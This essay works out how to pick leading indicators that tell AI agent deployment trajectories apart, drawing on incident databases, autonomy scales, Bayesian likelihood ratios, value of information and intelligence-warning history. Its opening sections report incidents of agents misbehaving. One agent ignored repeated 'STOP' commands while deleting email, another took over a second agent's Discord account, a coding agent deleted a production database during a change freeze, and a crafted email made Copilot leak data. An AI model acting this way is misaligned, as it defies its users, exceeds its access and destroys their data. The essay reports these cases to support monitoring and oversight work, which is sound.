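# Leading Indicators for Telling AI Agent Deployment Trajectories Apart

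## Indicators, AI agents and deployment trajectories

A leading indicator is an observable event or measurement that changes early enough for people to act before an outcome occurs. Intelligence analysts, for example, watch capital flight and food shortages for signs that a government may fall. AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code, sending messages or making purchases. Their use could spread while people still approve most of their actions. People could also give agents far more freedom, with good or bad results, or give them that freedom and then take it away after failures. People planning for these futures now want leading indicators to tell which one is coming.

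Counts of agent incidents look like the obvious place to start. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts on the social network X in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. In one, an agent went on deleting and archiving a user's email through several "STOP" commands. In another, an agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over a second agent's account and kept posting. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, found 65 such incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has kept counting. Its figure for July 2026 was over 300, nearly double June's, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). (That is roughly where the count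 already stood in March, so either June was a dip or the counting rule changed in between.)

Incidents rose 4.9-fold over those months. Agents may have become more dangerous, people may have run many more of them, or users may have got into the habit of posting better evidence, such as screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to address the reporting explanation by also tracking related posts. Posts that their software flagged as possible reports of misbehaviour rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that paired AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so general chatter doesn't account for the rise in incidents. Neither baseline measures how much people used agents, though, and the paper leaves all three explanations open.

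The AI Incident Database, a longer-running public collection that covers all kinds of AI and draws heavily on news reports, has the same problem. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the growth since 2023, when the count was 149, as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to check AI systems. That may well be true, but the count alone doesn't establish it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of incidents with usage, describes two opposing biases in the database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity with AI means that any given mishap attracts less coverage.

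### Agents, autonomy and incidents

AI agents are hard to count partly because, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*, the term has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. An adoption survey may therefore count both a chatbot that can call a search engine and a system that works alone all night as agents.

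Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing each step. Scales for measuring it predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea robots, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user.

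| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers, supplies passwords, signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can hit an emergency off-switch |

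Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a weak one can run unattended. An indicator set therefore can't use test scores to measure autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which in their examples depends largely on the tools the agent can use. An agent that only runs calculations in the background, with no one watching, is highly autonomous but can do little damage.

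Two features of the scale matter for tracking levels over time. First, Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible "user", so an agent that seeks approval from a second agent could be at level 4 with no person involved. Second, they raise rubber-stamping as an open problem. If an approver accepts every request without checking it, the product is still classified as level 4, but the agent works much as it would at level 5.

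A deployment trajectory is the change over several years in how widely people use agents, how much autonomy they grant them and how often the agents cause harm. All three are needed because use can grow by the same amount under tight supervision or almost none.

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but the exact definition depends on the database. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm to people's health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and "hazard" for events that plausibly could have. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds together but labels them separately. It contrasts two cases from mid-2025. In the first, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database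 during a freeze on changes, which was a real loss. In the second, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but no one documented harm to a customer. Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve harm to a real party.

New disclosures can change an incident count even faster than new definitions can. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that the number of publicly known agent incidents rose from dozens to tens of thousands within days in September 2026. Agents' behavior surely did not worsen that much in so short a time. Most of the newly disclosed incidents had caused no known real-world harm, so a database using the OECD's definition would probably exclude most of them.

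### Indicators, indications and thresholds

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for law-enforcement intelligence analysts, defines an indicator of a phenomenon X as a set of observable conditions or events that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. It describes a good indicator as one that analysts can observe and collect, and that is valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is the hardest of these criteria to meet for AI agents.

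An analyst writes down an indicator in advance, and an indication is a later observation that matches it. Suppose that at the start of 2025 an analyst had listed "an agent destroys live business data against explicit instructions" as an indicator that firms were granting autonomy faster than they could control it. The Replit deletion that July would have been an indication. The order matters because someone who decides what the deletion is a sign of only after reading about it can fit it to almost any story.

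Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome it is compared with. The yearly total of an incident database is a lagging indicator of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) puts the gap between an event and its report at days to months, and the total isn't known until the year ends. If a popular coding agent's default settings changed to let it run commands without asking, that change would be a leading indicator, since it would come before any deletions that resulted. The same series can also lag one outcome and lead another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the mostly minor incidents in their collection as precursors of more serious ones. If they are right, a count of these minor incidents is also a leading indicator of more serious harm. Their data can't settle whether they are, because they detected no catastrophic incidents.

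A threshold is the value of an indicator at which someone acts. In *Scheming in the wild*, a language model scored each report from 0 to 9 on how clearly it showed covert or misaligned behaviour, and reports that scored 5 or more counted. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents over five months. With the same agents and the same indicator, a threshold of 6 would have given 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

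### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

The right threshold depends on which mistakes are tolerable. In a hypothetical example, a regulator checks an alarm every quarter for each of 50 companies that use agents. That makes 200 checks a year, 10 of which are followed by a serious incident.

| | Serious incident followed | No serious incident followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 (hits) | 19 (false alarms) | 27 |
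| No alarm | 2 (misses) | 171 (correct silence) | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The alarm caught 8 of the 10 incidents and went off wrongly in only a tenth of the quiet quarters, but 19 of its 27 alarms were false. This is because the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs before anyone looks at specific evidence, is 5%. There were 190 quiet quarters, so false alarms in a tenth of them outnumbered the 8 correct alarms. If serious incidents followed in half of the 200 company-quarters, the same alarm would produce 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and a regulator could mostly trust it. A lower threshold would catch one or both of the missed incidents but produce more false alarms.

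In real monitoring of agents, few flagged cases turn out to be credible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, passed 183,420 of them to a stronger model, which found 895 credible, or about one in 205. That rate is fine for a first filter, since the second model can discard the rest at little cost, but it would be far too low for triggering emergency action.

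The misses are harder to count because the stronger model never scored the 3.2 million posts that the cheaper one discarded, and many incidents never reach X. An incident can count only if someone notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that most of the observatory's 2026 cases came from software developers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes similar filtering in public databases, where someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it in scope. Any estimate of an alarm's hit rate from such data covers only the incidents that passed every step.

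### Who uses indicators, and how early they need them

Of those who use indicators, governments have the least time to act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider responses ranging from a meeting with a model's developer to emergency powers, and argue that an effective response may need information within hours or even minutes. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. On that timescale, even accurate official reports would arrive after the government had to decide.

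Companies decide more slowly how much to let an agent do in the first place. The TrustX framework sorts an organisation's in-house agents into risk tiers. It describes autonomy using the five levels of Feng and colleagues, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or working environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it, so the indicator to watch would be a change in the agent's tools, well before anything went wrong. Insurers need to know whether incidents are rising faster than use before they next set premiums.

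Legislators who are deciding whether to require audits, or to restrict what agents may do without approval, need the longest warning. The lead time must cover the delay before the indicator becomes visible, the time it takes to decide, and the time before the decision has any effect. If incident figures arrive two months late, a rule takes ten months to pass, and auditors need a year to get ready, the indicator has to change two years before the harm that the audits are meant to prevent. Even a monthly incident count is very likely too late for that purpose.

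### The same evidence under every trajectory

An indicator can be accurate, early and closely watched without helping to tell one trajectory from another. For example, a doubling in reports of agent incidents over a year could fit several trajectories, because the number of reports equals the amount of use, times the incidents per unit of use, times the share of incidents that are reported. Reports would double if use doubled under steady supervision and nothing else changed. They would also double if people delegated much more to agents that were getting safer, so that use quadrupled while incidents per unit of use halved. If agents were getting more dangerous, a 25% rise in use and a 60% rise in the incident rate would have the same effect. Reports could double even at the start of a retreat, if firms cut their use by a fifth after a scandal while frightened staff reported two and a half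 times as large a share of incidents.

Better data collection doesn't solve this problem. Even if a serious incident followed every time the regulator's alarm sounded, and at no other time, the alarm would not separate these futures if serious incidents were equally common in all of them. Pherson Associates call such indicators non-diagnostic and advise analysts to dismiss them. The usual measure of diagnostic value is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one trajectory divided by its probability under another. For the doubling of reports, it may be close to one. Incidents per thousand agent actions would distinguish the trajectories better, since in the example that figure halves when delegation is going well and rises by 60% when it is going badly. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, public disclosures don't include the number of actions agents took, which is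 needed to compute it.

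## Measuring whether an indicator separates one trajectory from another

A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) uses this example to explain why evidence that fits every hypothesis may have no diagnostic value. Heuer wrote for CIA analysts, and thought they commonly found that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fitted the rival ones.

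His remedy is mostly a change in the order of work. The analyst draws up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Heuer has the analyst work across the rows first, asking how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, whereas people naturally work down a column, asking how well the evidence supports one hypothesis. His example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and then do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi spies are more likely if retaliation is coming.

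Plus and minus signs are enough to eliminate indicators that are consistent with every trajectory. Ranking the remaining indicators requires numbers, and Heuer suggests asking, for each cell of the table, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

### The likelihood ratio

Take two trajectories, A and B, and an indicator E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trajectory once E has appeared:

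P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E), the overall probability of the indicator:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The odds of A against B after the observation equal the likelihood ratio times the odds beforehand. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA trials in which analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios and a machine did the multiplying. In his example, foreign troops move up to a border. If that is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double, whatever they were before.

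Suppose that trajectories A and B each have a probability of 50%, and that an indicator has a 0.6 probability of appearing by its deadline under A and 0.2 under B. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of A to B go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability of A rises to 75%. If the deadline passes without it, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the probability of A falls to 33%.

Not seeing something is evidence of its absence only if people would have noticed it had it been there. Shortly before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer points out that there would also have been little to see if the government was hiding its preparations, so the likelihood ratio for the lack of signs was close to 1. For the same reason, a quarter with few reports in a public incident database is weak evidence that agents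 are safe if firms seldom disclose their failures.

A high probability under one hypothesis can mislead just as badly when the evidence is almost as likely under the alternative. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes CIA forecasts from the mid-1970s, gives the example of an Israeli finance minister saying that the economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst puts the probability of such a remark at 0.99 if Israel is planning a major attack on Syria, and at 0.8 if it isn't. The remark therefore raises the probability of an attack only from 10% to 12%. Schweitzer also warns against ever entering a probability of zero, because a hypothesis multiplied by zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later.

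Zlotnick found two complications that matter for AI agents. The first is that a likelihood ratio depends on the rival hypothesis as much as on the evidence. If the alternative to invasion comes to mean "heavy pressure just short of invasion", troops at the border are almost as likely under that alternative as under invasion, and the ratio drops to about 1. An indicator therefore has a separate likelihood ratio for each pair of trajectories.

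The second complication is that some evidence affects the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to stop the shipments. An analyst who ignored that effect would raise the odds of missiles, because such warnings are more likely if missiles are on their way. A new law that requires a person's approval before an agent spends money is similar, since legislators might pass it because agents are failing, and it would also make close supervision more likely. Zlotnick suggests imagining that the trajectories were equally likely before the news and judging directly what the odds would be after it. Those odds can serve as the ratio.

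### Value of information

The likelihood ratio is the right tool once an observation has come in, but someone choosing what to watch doesn't yet know whether it will. A rare sign with a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B has a likelihood ratio of 20. If A and B start out equally likely, seeing the sign raises the probability of A from 50% to 95%. But the sign has only about a 1% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't, the probability of A falls to 49.5%.

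Comparing the two indicators requires a measure of how far a belief has moved. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each trajectory, take the new probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add up the results. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the amount needed to settle a question between two equally probable answers. When the first indicator appears and A goes from 50% to 75%, the divergence is

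0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study that collected forecasting questions about AI risk, define the value of information of a question as the expected divergence, which is the average over its possible answers:

Value of information = P(E) × divergence if E appears + P(not E) × divergence if it doesn't

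| | First indicator | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under A and B | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.02 and 0.001 |
| Likelihood ratio if it appears | 3 | 20 |
| Chance that it appears | 0.40 | 0.0105 |
| Divergence if it appears | 0.189 bits | 0.724 bits |
| Chance that it doesn't | 0.60 | 0.9895 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.082 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| Value of information | 0.12 bits | 0.008 bits |

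The indicator with the modest ratio is worth about sixteen times as much.

*Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) concludes that the likelihood ratio is a poor guide to which question to ask. Its data cover the gender, hair length, clothing and other features of about 500 passers-by on a university campus in San Diego. No woman had a beard, so a beard identified someone as a man with certainty, and its likelihood ratio was infinite. Yet someone allowed to ask only about beards would have guessed a stranger's gender correctly just 59% of the time. Asking only about hair length would have given 93%, even though the answer never makes gender certain. People seem to sense that the ratio is a poor guide. When Nelson had students rank four questions by usefulness, none of the 148 usable rankings matched the order that the ratios gave.

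A rare event can still belong on a watch list if it would be hard to miss and would raise a trajectory's probability to 95%, because writing it down in advance takes almost no effort. Analysts should spend their time on signs that are more likely to appear.

The most anyone can learn depends on how uncertain they were to begin with, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the value of information by its maximum, the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the starting probabilities. This allows indicators to be compared across people who start from very different views. At even odds between two trajectories, the entropy is one bit, so the first indicator provides 12% of the maximum. If trajectory A had started at a probability of 10%, the entropy would have been 0.47 bits and the same indicator would have provided 0.048 bits, or 10% of the maximum.

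The 10% case has a strange feature. If the indicator appears, A rises to 25%, and the analyst is now less certain than before: entropy has gone up from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. Scored by the reduction in entropy, the observation did harm. Scored by divergence, it was worth 0.13 bits. Nelson notes that the two scores can differ for a single answer but always agree on the average over all answers. (The technical appendix to *Conditional Trees* treats them as equal even for a single answer, a slip that does no harm to the averages.)

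The indicator also would not change a simple bet on A or B in that case. B remains the better guess whether the probability of A ends at 25% or 5%, so the indicator is worthless by another measure that Nelson compares, the gain in the chance of guessing right. It would still be useful to a regulator who would order audits once the probability of A passed 20%. Measuring in bits is a sensible default when many people with different decisions will use the same list, but anyone with one particular decision should check whether an indicator could change it.

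### Value of discrimination

People who plan for AI agents often start from different views, and an indicator can be informative to each of them without bringing them any closer together. McCaslin and colleagues measure this with the value of discrimination. Their measure of disagreement is roughly how much each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. One simple version adds the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. The value of discrimination is then

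current disagreement − expected disagreement once the answer is in.

The two people may also disagree about how likely the indicator is to appear, so the calculation combines their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

In a hypothetical example, two analysts estimate the probability that giving agents much more freedom will go badly. The first says 20% and the second says 60%, a disagreement of 1.03 bits. Both accept that an indicator will appear with probability 0.6 if things are going badly and 0.2 if they are going well. If it appears, the first analyst moves to 43% and the second to 82%. If it doesn't, they move to 11% and 43%. Their expected disagreement after checking the indicator is 0.89 bits, so its value of discrimination is about 0.15 bits, or 14% of their original disagreement.

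Suppose the pessimist and the optimist now consider a doubling in reports of agent incidents. The pessimist takes it as a sign of failing agents and gives it a probability of 0.6 if things are going badly and 0.3 if they are going well. The optimist thinks that firms with their agents under control report more candidly, and reverses the two probabilities. If reports double, the optimist's probability that things are going badly falls to 11%, the pessimist's rises to 75%, and their disagreement nearly triples. The indicator's value of discrimination is about −0.5 bits, although each of them, calculating alone, would put its value of information at 6% or 7% of the maximum. A group that ranked indicators only by averaging its members' values of information could therefore favor ones that deepen its disagreements.

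### More than two trajectories

Four trajectories form six pairs, so each indicator has six likelihood ratios. Nelson tried averaging the ratios over all the pairs, using data on medical tests for three diseases, and every test that could change beliefs at all came out as infinitely useful. The value of information doesn't require averaging over pairs, because it is calculated as a sum over all the trajectories.

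The four trajectories described earlier can be called supervised growth, safe delegation, unsafe delegation and retreat. In supervised growth, use grows while people keep approving most consequential actions. In both kinds of delegation, autonomy rises fast, but incidents per unit of use fall if it is safe and rise if it is unsafe. In retreat, people withdraw autonomy after failures, new rules or a loss of funding. The probabilities below are invented, and the four trajectories start out equally likely.

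| Indicator, within a year | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular coding agent starts running commands without asking, by default | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 bits |
| Large firms bring back human approval for actions agents had taken alone | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 bits |
| Incidents per thousand agent actions rise by half | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.21 bits |
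| Reports of agent incidents double | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 bits |

Four equally likely trajectories have an entropy of two bits, so the best of these indicators provides 22% of the information needed to identify the trajectory, while the doubling in reports provides less than 2%.

The change in default settings has the highest value of information, but it can't separate safe from unsafe delegation because its probability is 0.8 under both. The rise in incidents per thousand actions has half the value of information but a likelihood ratio of 14 for that pair, so an insurer who already assumes that autonomy is rising fast should prefer the incident indicator. Value of information is useful for a first sort, and the pairwise ratios then show which trajectories each indicator separates.

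Collecting evidence also takes time and money. *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems* (Borden, 1998) describes a program that chooses what to measure next by how many bits of information it yields per second. The program has to decide whether a fictional country is about to start hostilities, on heightened alert, holding an exercise or behaving normally. In the paper's invented data, checking how active the fast patrol boats are takes 120 seconds, and checking whether the leadership's posture is loose, normal or tight takes five. If the four situations are equally likely, the patrol boats yield about 0.31 bits and the leadership's posture about 0.10, but the posture yields more than seven times as much per second. For agents, an analyst might instead divide the bits by the months spent waiting for a survey, or by the price of access to a firm's logs.

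### Pherson's criteria and the Indicators Validator

All these calculations assume that someone can measure the indicator properly. Pherson Associates' five criteria for a good indicator cover both that assumption and diagnostic value. Pherson Associates lists the criteria without defining each one, so the definitions below use the ordinary meanings of the words.

| Criterion | Question to ask | How an indicator for AI agents could fail it |
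|---|---|---|
| Observable | Can someone collect it in time? | It needs a count of actions that firms don't publish |
| Valid | Does it measure what it is supposed to stand for? | It counts approvals as supervision, though the approvers accept everything |
| Reliable | Would two careful people record the same value? | Two surveys use different definitions of an agent |
| Stable | Does the measurement mean the same from year to year? | A database widens its definition of an incident |
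| Unique | Is it improbable under the other trajectories? | It would appear in three futures out of four |

Only uniqueness directly concerns diagnosticity, and the likelihood ratio expresses uniqueness as a matter of degree. Observability, reliability and stability concern data quality. Validity partly concerns both, since an invalid measure can accurately track the wrong thing. For example, a count of rubber-stamped approvals could look much the same under supervised growth and unsafe delegation.

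Poor data also reduces diagnostic value. If whoever records the earlier indicator, with probabilities of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, gets it wrong one time in five in either direction, the probability of a recorded appearance becomes 0.56 under A and 0.32 under B. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.75, and the value of information drops from 0.12 to 0.04 bits, a loss of about two-thirds. This calculation assumes random errors at the same rate under both trajectories. If the error rate differs between them, as when frightened staff report more during a retreat, the record can show a difference that isn't there.

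Pherson Associates' Indicators Validator is a procedure for testing uniqueness that uses words instead of probabilities. The analyst first lists mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table, then brainstorms indicators for each scenario and lists them down the side. The analyst then rates every indicator under every scenario on a five-point scale from "highly likely to appear" to "highly unlikely to appear". An analyst might rate the four indicators above as follows:

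| Indicator | Supervised growth | Safe delegation | Unsafe delegation | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands without asking | Unlikely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely |
| Human approval returns | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely |
| Incident rate up by half | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Likely | Could appear |
| Incident reports double | Could appear | Could appear | Likely | Could appear |

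In the fourth step, the analyst sorts the table so that the most diagnostic indicators come first, and checks that every scenario has enough of them. The example table would fail this check because none of its indicators is most likely under supervised growth. The only sign of that scenario would be that the other scenarios' indicators had not appeared. The analyst would have to add an indicator for it, perhaps firms hiring more people to review agents' work as use grows.

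The fifth step is to drop indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings. The doubling in reports has none, so this step removes it. Heuer, whose method has a similar step, advises keeping such items on a separate list. They may become useful if someone revises the scenarios. The last step is to track the remaining indicators and keep thinking of new ones.

Here the Validator comes close to the ranking in bits with far less effort, and a group can fill in the table in an afternoon. However, its elimination rule can keep an indicator that is highly unlikely under all four trajectories. For example, the withdrawal of every large developer's agents from sale on the same day would pass with four "highly unlikely" ratings, although analysts would learn little by waiting for it. The third step partly guards against this by also having the analyst ask whether an indicator is unique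 to one scenario, but someone who only counts ratings will miss the problem.

### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. AI agents have never spread through an economy before, so there are no past cases from which to count how often incident reports doubled. Schweitzer admits that the CIA's figures were "educated guesses", and critics of the method told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on the exact number.

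Zlotnick answered that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, only less visibly. That is correct, but it is a better argument for writing numbers down than for trusting them. Borden argues more modestly that subjective estimates are probably the best available when events are rare, and that no system can be better than the data it is built from. The CIA's reports on the Middle East listed each analyst's figures separately and plotted the range of their conclusions around a central estimate, so readers could see how far the experts disagreed.

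Guesses used to choose indicators only need to be accurate enough to put the indicators in roughly the right order. Replacing each guess with a range tests whether they are. If the first two-trajectory indicator has a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 under A and 0.1 to 0.3 under B, it is worth at worst 0.030 bits, when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. In the most favorable case for the rare sign, its probability is 0.05 instead of 0.02 under A and zero under B, which makes its likelihood ratio infinite, but it is still worth only 0.025 bits. The first indicator therefore ranks higher throughout, even though its value could be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.30 bits.

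Other rankings are more fragile. Among the four indicators for the four trajectories, the change in default settings scored 0.44 bits and the return of human approval scored 0.40. If the estimated probability of the new default under unsafe delegation is lowered from 0.8 to 0.7, the two indicators change places. Nobody can tell 0.8 from 0.7 in a case like this, so the two should count as tied.

Errors of 0.1 in every probability could raise the doubling in reports to at most 0.11 bits, while the top two indicators would stay above 0.2 bits even if such errors lowered them as much as possible. Only incidents per thousand actions could fall below the doubling in reports, to 0.09 bits, and only if all the errors were in the least favorable direction for it at once.

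Heuer recommends a similar check on the few items that drive a conclusion, partly because it shows the analyst what to investigate next. If an indicator's place on the list depends on one estimate, such as how often incident rates would rise under a retreat, a week spent studying comparable cases in other industries will help more than another round of brainstorming. Estimates also go out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Zlotnick remarks that no government's assurance is permanent. Analysts should likewise date the likelihood ratio they assign to a developer's promise to keep a person in charge of its agents.

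## The record of warning indicators in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have relied on lists of indicators since the start of the Cold War, so their record is the longest available test of the method. In the late 1940s, as tension with the Soviet Union rose over Berlin, small groups of American analysts began listing activities that might precede an attack, as Grabo (1987) recounts in *Warning Intelligence*. Grabo spent 30 years as a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense and also wrote *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972). After North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 surprised most officials in Washington, the intelligence agencies set up what became the Watch Committee, which lasted 25 years. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, Canada's intelligence chiefs also wanted an indications system but got a series of papers on whether war was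 imminent.

### Lists of war preparations

Patton (1959), in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, described the American system from the inside. He defined an indicator strictly, as a major step that the Soviet Union had to take before it was ready to fight. If a step really is necessary and someone would have noticed it, its absence is good evidence that war isn't coming. But armies take many of the same steps for training or out of fear, so seeing one may mean little. Patton therefore also asked which steps would follow only, or most likely, from a decision to attack, which is a question about the likelihood ratio, though he didn't use the term.

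The lists had four stages: the long-term build-up of military capabilities, steps to ready the country for any eventuality, the alerting and positioning of forces for a specific attack, and actions just before the attack. Early steps were ambiguous, but late ones were so urgent and costly that a government would be unlikely to take them unless it meant to fight. The stages also gave analysts a rough idea of how much time was left.

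Patton and his colleagues planned separate lists for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice on their daily rounds that some subway stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Together, those signs could support a suspicion that the city was preparing its civil defences. Travellers on Soviet railways would get a list of things to look for from the train window.

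Each Monday the committee's staff of 25 drew up an agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held its own meeting. On Wednesday senior officers went through the evidence for two or three hours and drafted their conclusions in the same meeting. The printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the same people could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour, which Patton thought was possible only because they had practised on minor issues every week.

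If several indications seemed to form a pattern, the committee told field collectors which other indicators to look for. It was supposed to warn leaders in steps. It would first express general unease, then issue a conditional warning naming the further actions that would mean war was close, and then issue an unconditional warning if the analysts became convinced.

Patton wanted warning analysts to assume, as a working hypothesis, that the Soviet Union was looking for a chance to attack and would try to do it by surprise. He also wanted them to always consider that a military exercise might be a deployment or a rehearsal. He acknowledged that the lists went out of date quickly and that nobody had produced a satisfactory one for missiles. They also worked poorly where tension was already high, because forces there might be as ready as they would ever be even if no one had decided to use them.

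Few people checked whether the indicators distinguished one kind of crisis from another. In the early 1960s the committee's staff had a list of 123 indicators. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, asked five experienced judges to rate 28 of them against each of seven hypotheses, which ranged from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The scale ran from +2, for strong evidence in favour, to −2, for strong evidence against. The ratings formed a table much like the one that the Indicators Validator would produce about half a century later.

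The judges agreed closely on many indicators. When they disagreed, it was often because they had interpreted a hypothesis such as "limited war" differently, and many of the disagreements shrank once they agreed on its meaning. Ramsey and Boerner then compared the average ratings of eight indicators across the hypotheses. Limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same profile, so those eight indicators could hardly have distinguished them. The three hypotheses involving general war had different profiles from the rest, largely because of expanded submarine operations, new codes and a sudden softening of propaganda.

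This was a test of whether experts agreed, and nobody compared their ratings with what happened in real crises. The ratings also left out how likely each indicator was to appear and how likely anyone was to detect it. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged this and wanted to repeat the work with all 123 indicators.

### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Israeli military intelligence had seen most of the preparations and had an explanation for nearly all of them.

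| What Israel saw | How analysts explained it |
|---|---|
| Egyptian troops, guns and bridging equipment moved up to the Suez Canal | A large exercise, which Egypt had announced for the first week of October |
| Syrian forces massed opposite the Golan Heights | Fear of an Israeli strike, after an air battle on 13 September in which Syria lost about a dozen aircraft |
| King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September that Syrian units were in position to attack | The same defensive build-up, since Syria would not fight without Egypt |
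| The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October | A quarrel with its allies, or Soviet fear of an Israeli attack |

These explanations rested on what Israelis later called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The belief was at first correct and was based on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking. But in late 1972 President Sadat stopped making these weapons a condition for war and settled on a limited war to seize a strip of land across the canal. Israeli analysts kept relying on the Concept after he had changed his plans.

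Earlier false alarms had made the Concept look better than it was. In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, raised the army's readiness at considerable expense, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged war very unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's standing rose. Egypt also called up reservists and sent them home several times that year. Each repetition made troops near the canal more likely without an imminent war, so the likelihood ratio for seeing them there fell towards 1.

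That reasoning works for the troops, guns and bridges, which would all be part of a large exercise, but not for the Soviet families, because an ally's exercise is no reason to evacuate children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts had put the probability of war at 2%, then given all the signs of an exercise a joint likelihood ratio of 3 and the evacuation a ratio of 10. The odds of war would have risen from 1:49 to 30:49, a probability of 38%. Zeira's analysts found the evacuation hard to explain, but still called the probability of war low on 5 October.

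A lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, Binyamin Siman-Tov, disagreed. In the first days of October he wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was cover for a real crossing, but his superior didn't pass them on. An Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, finally changed minds when he told the head of the Mossad on the night of 5 October that war would start the next day. Israel called up its reserves the next morning, and the attack came at two that afternoon.

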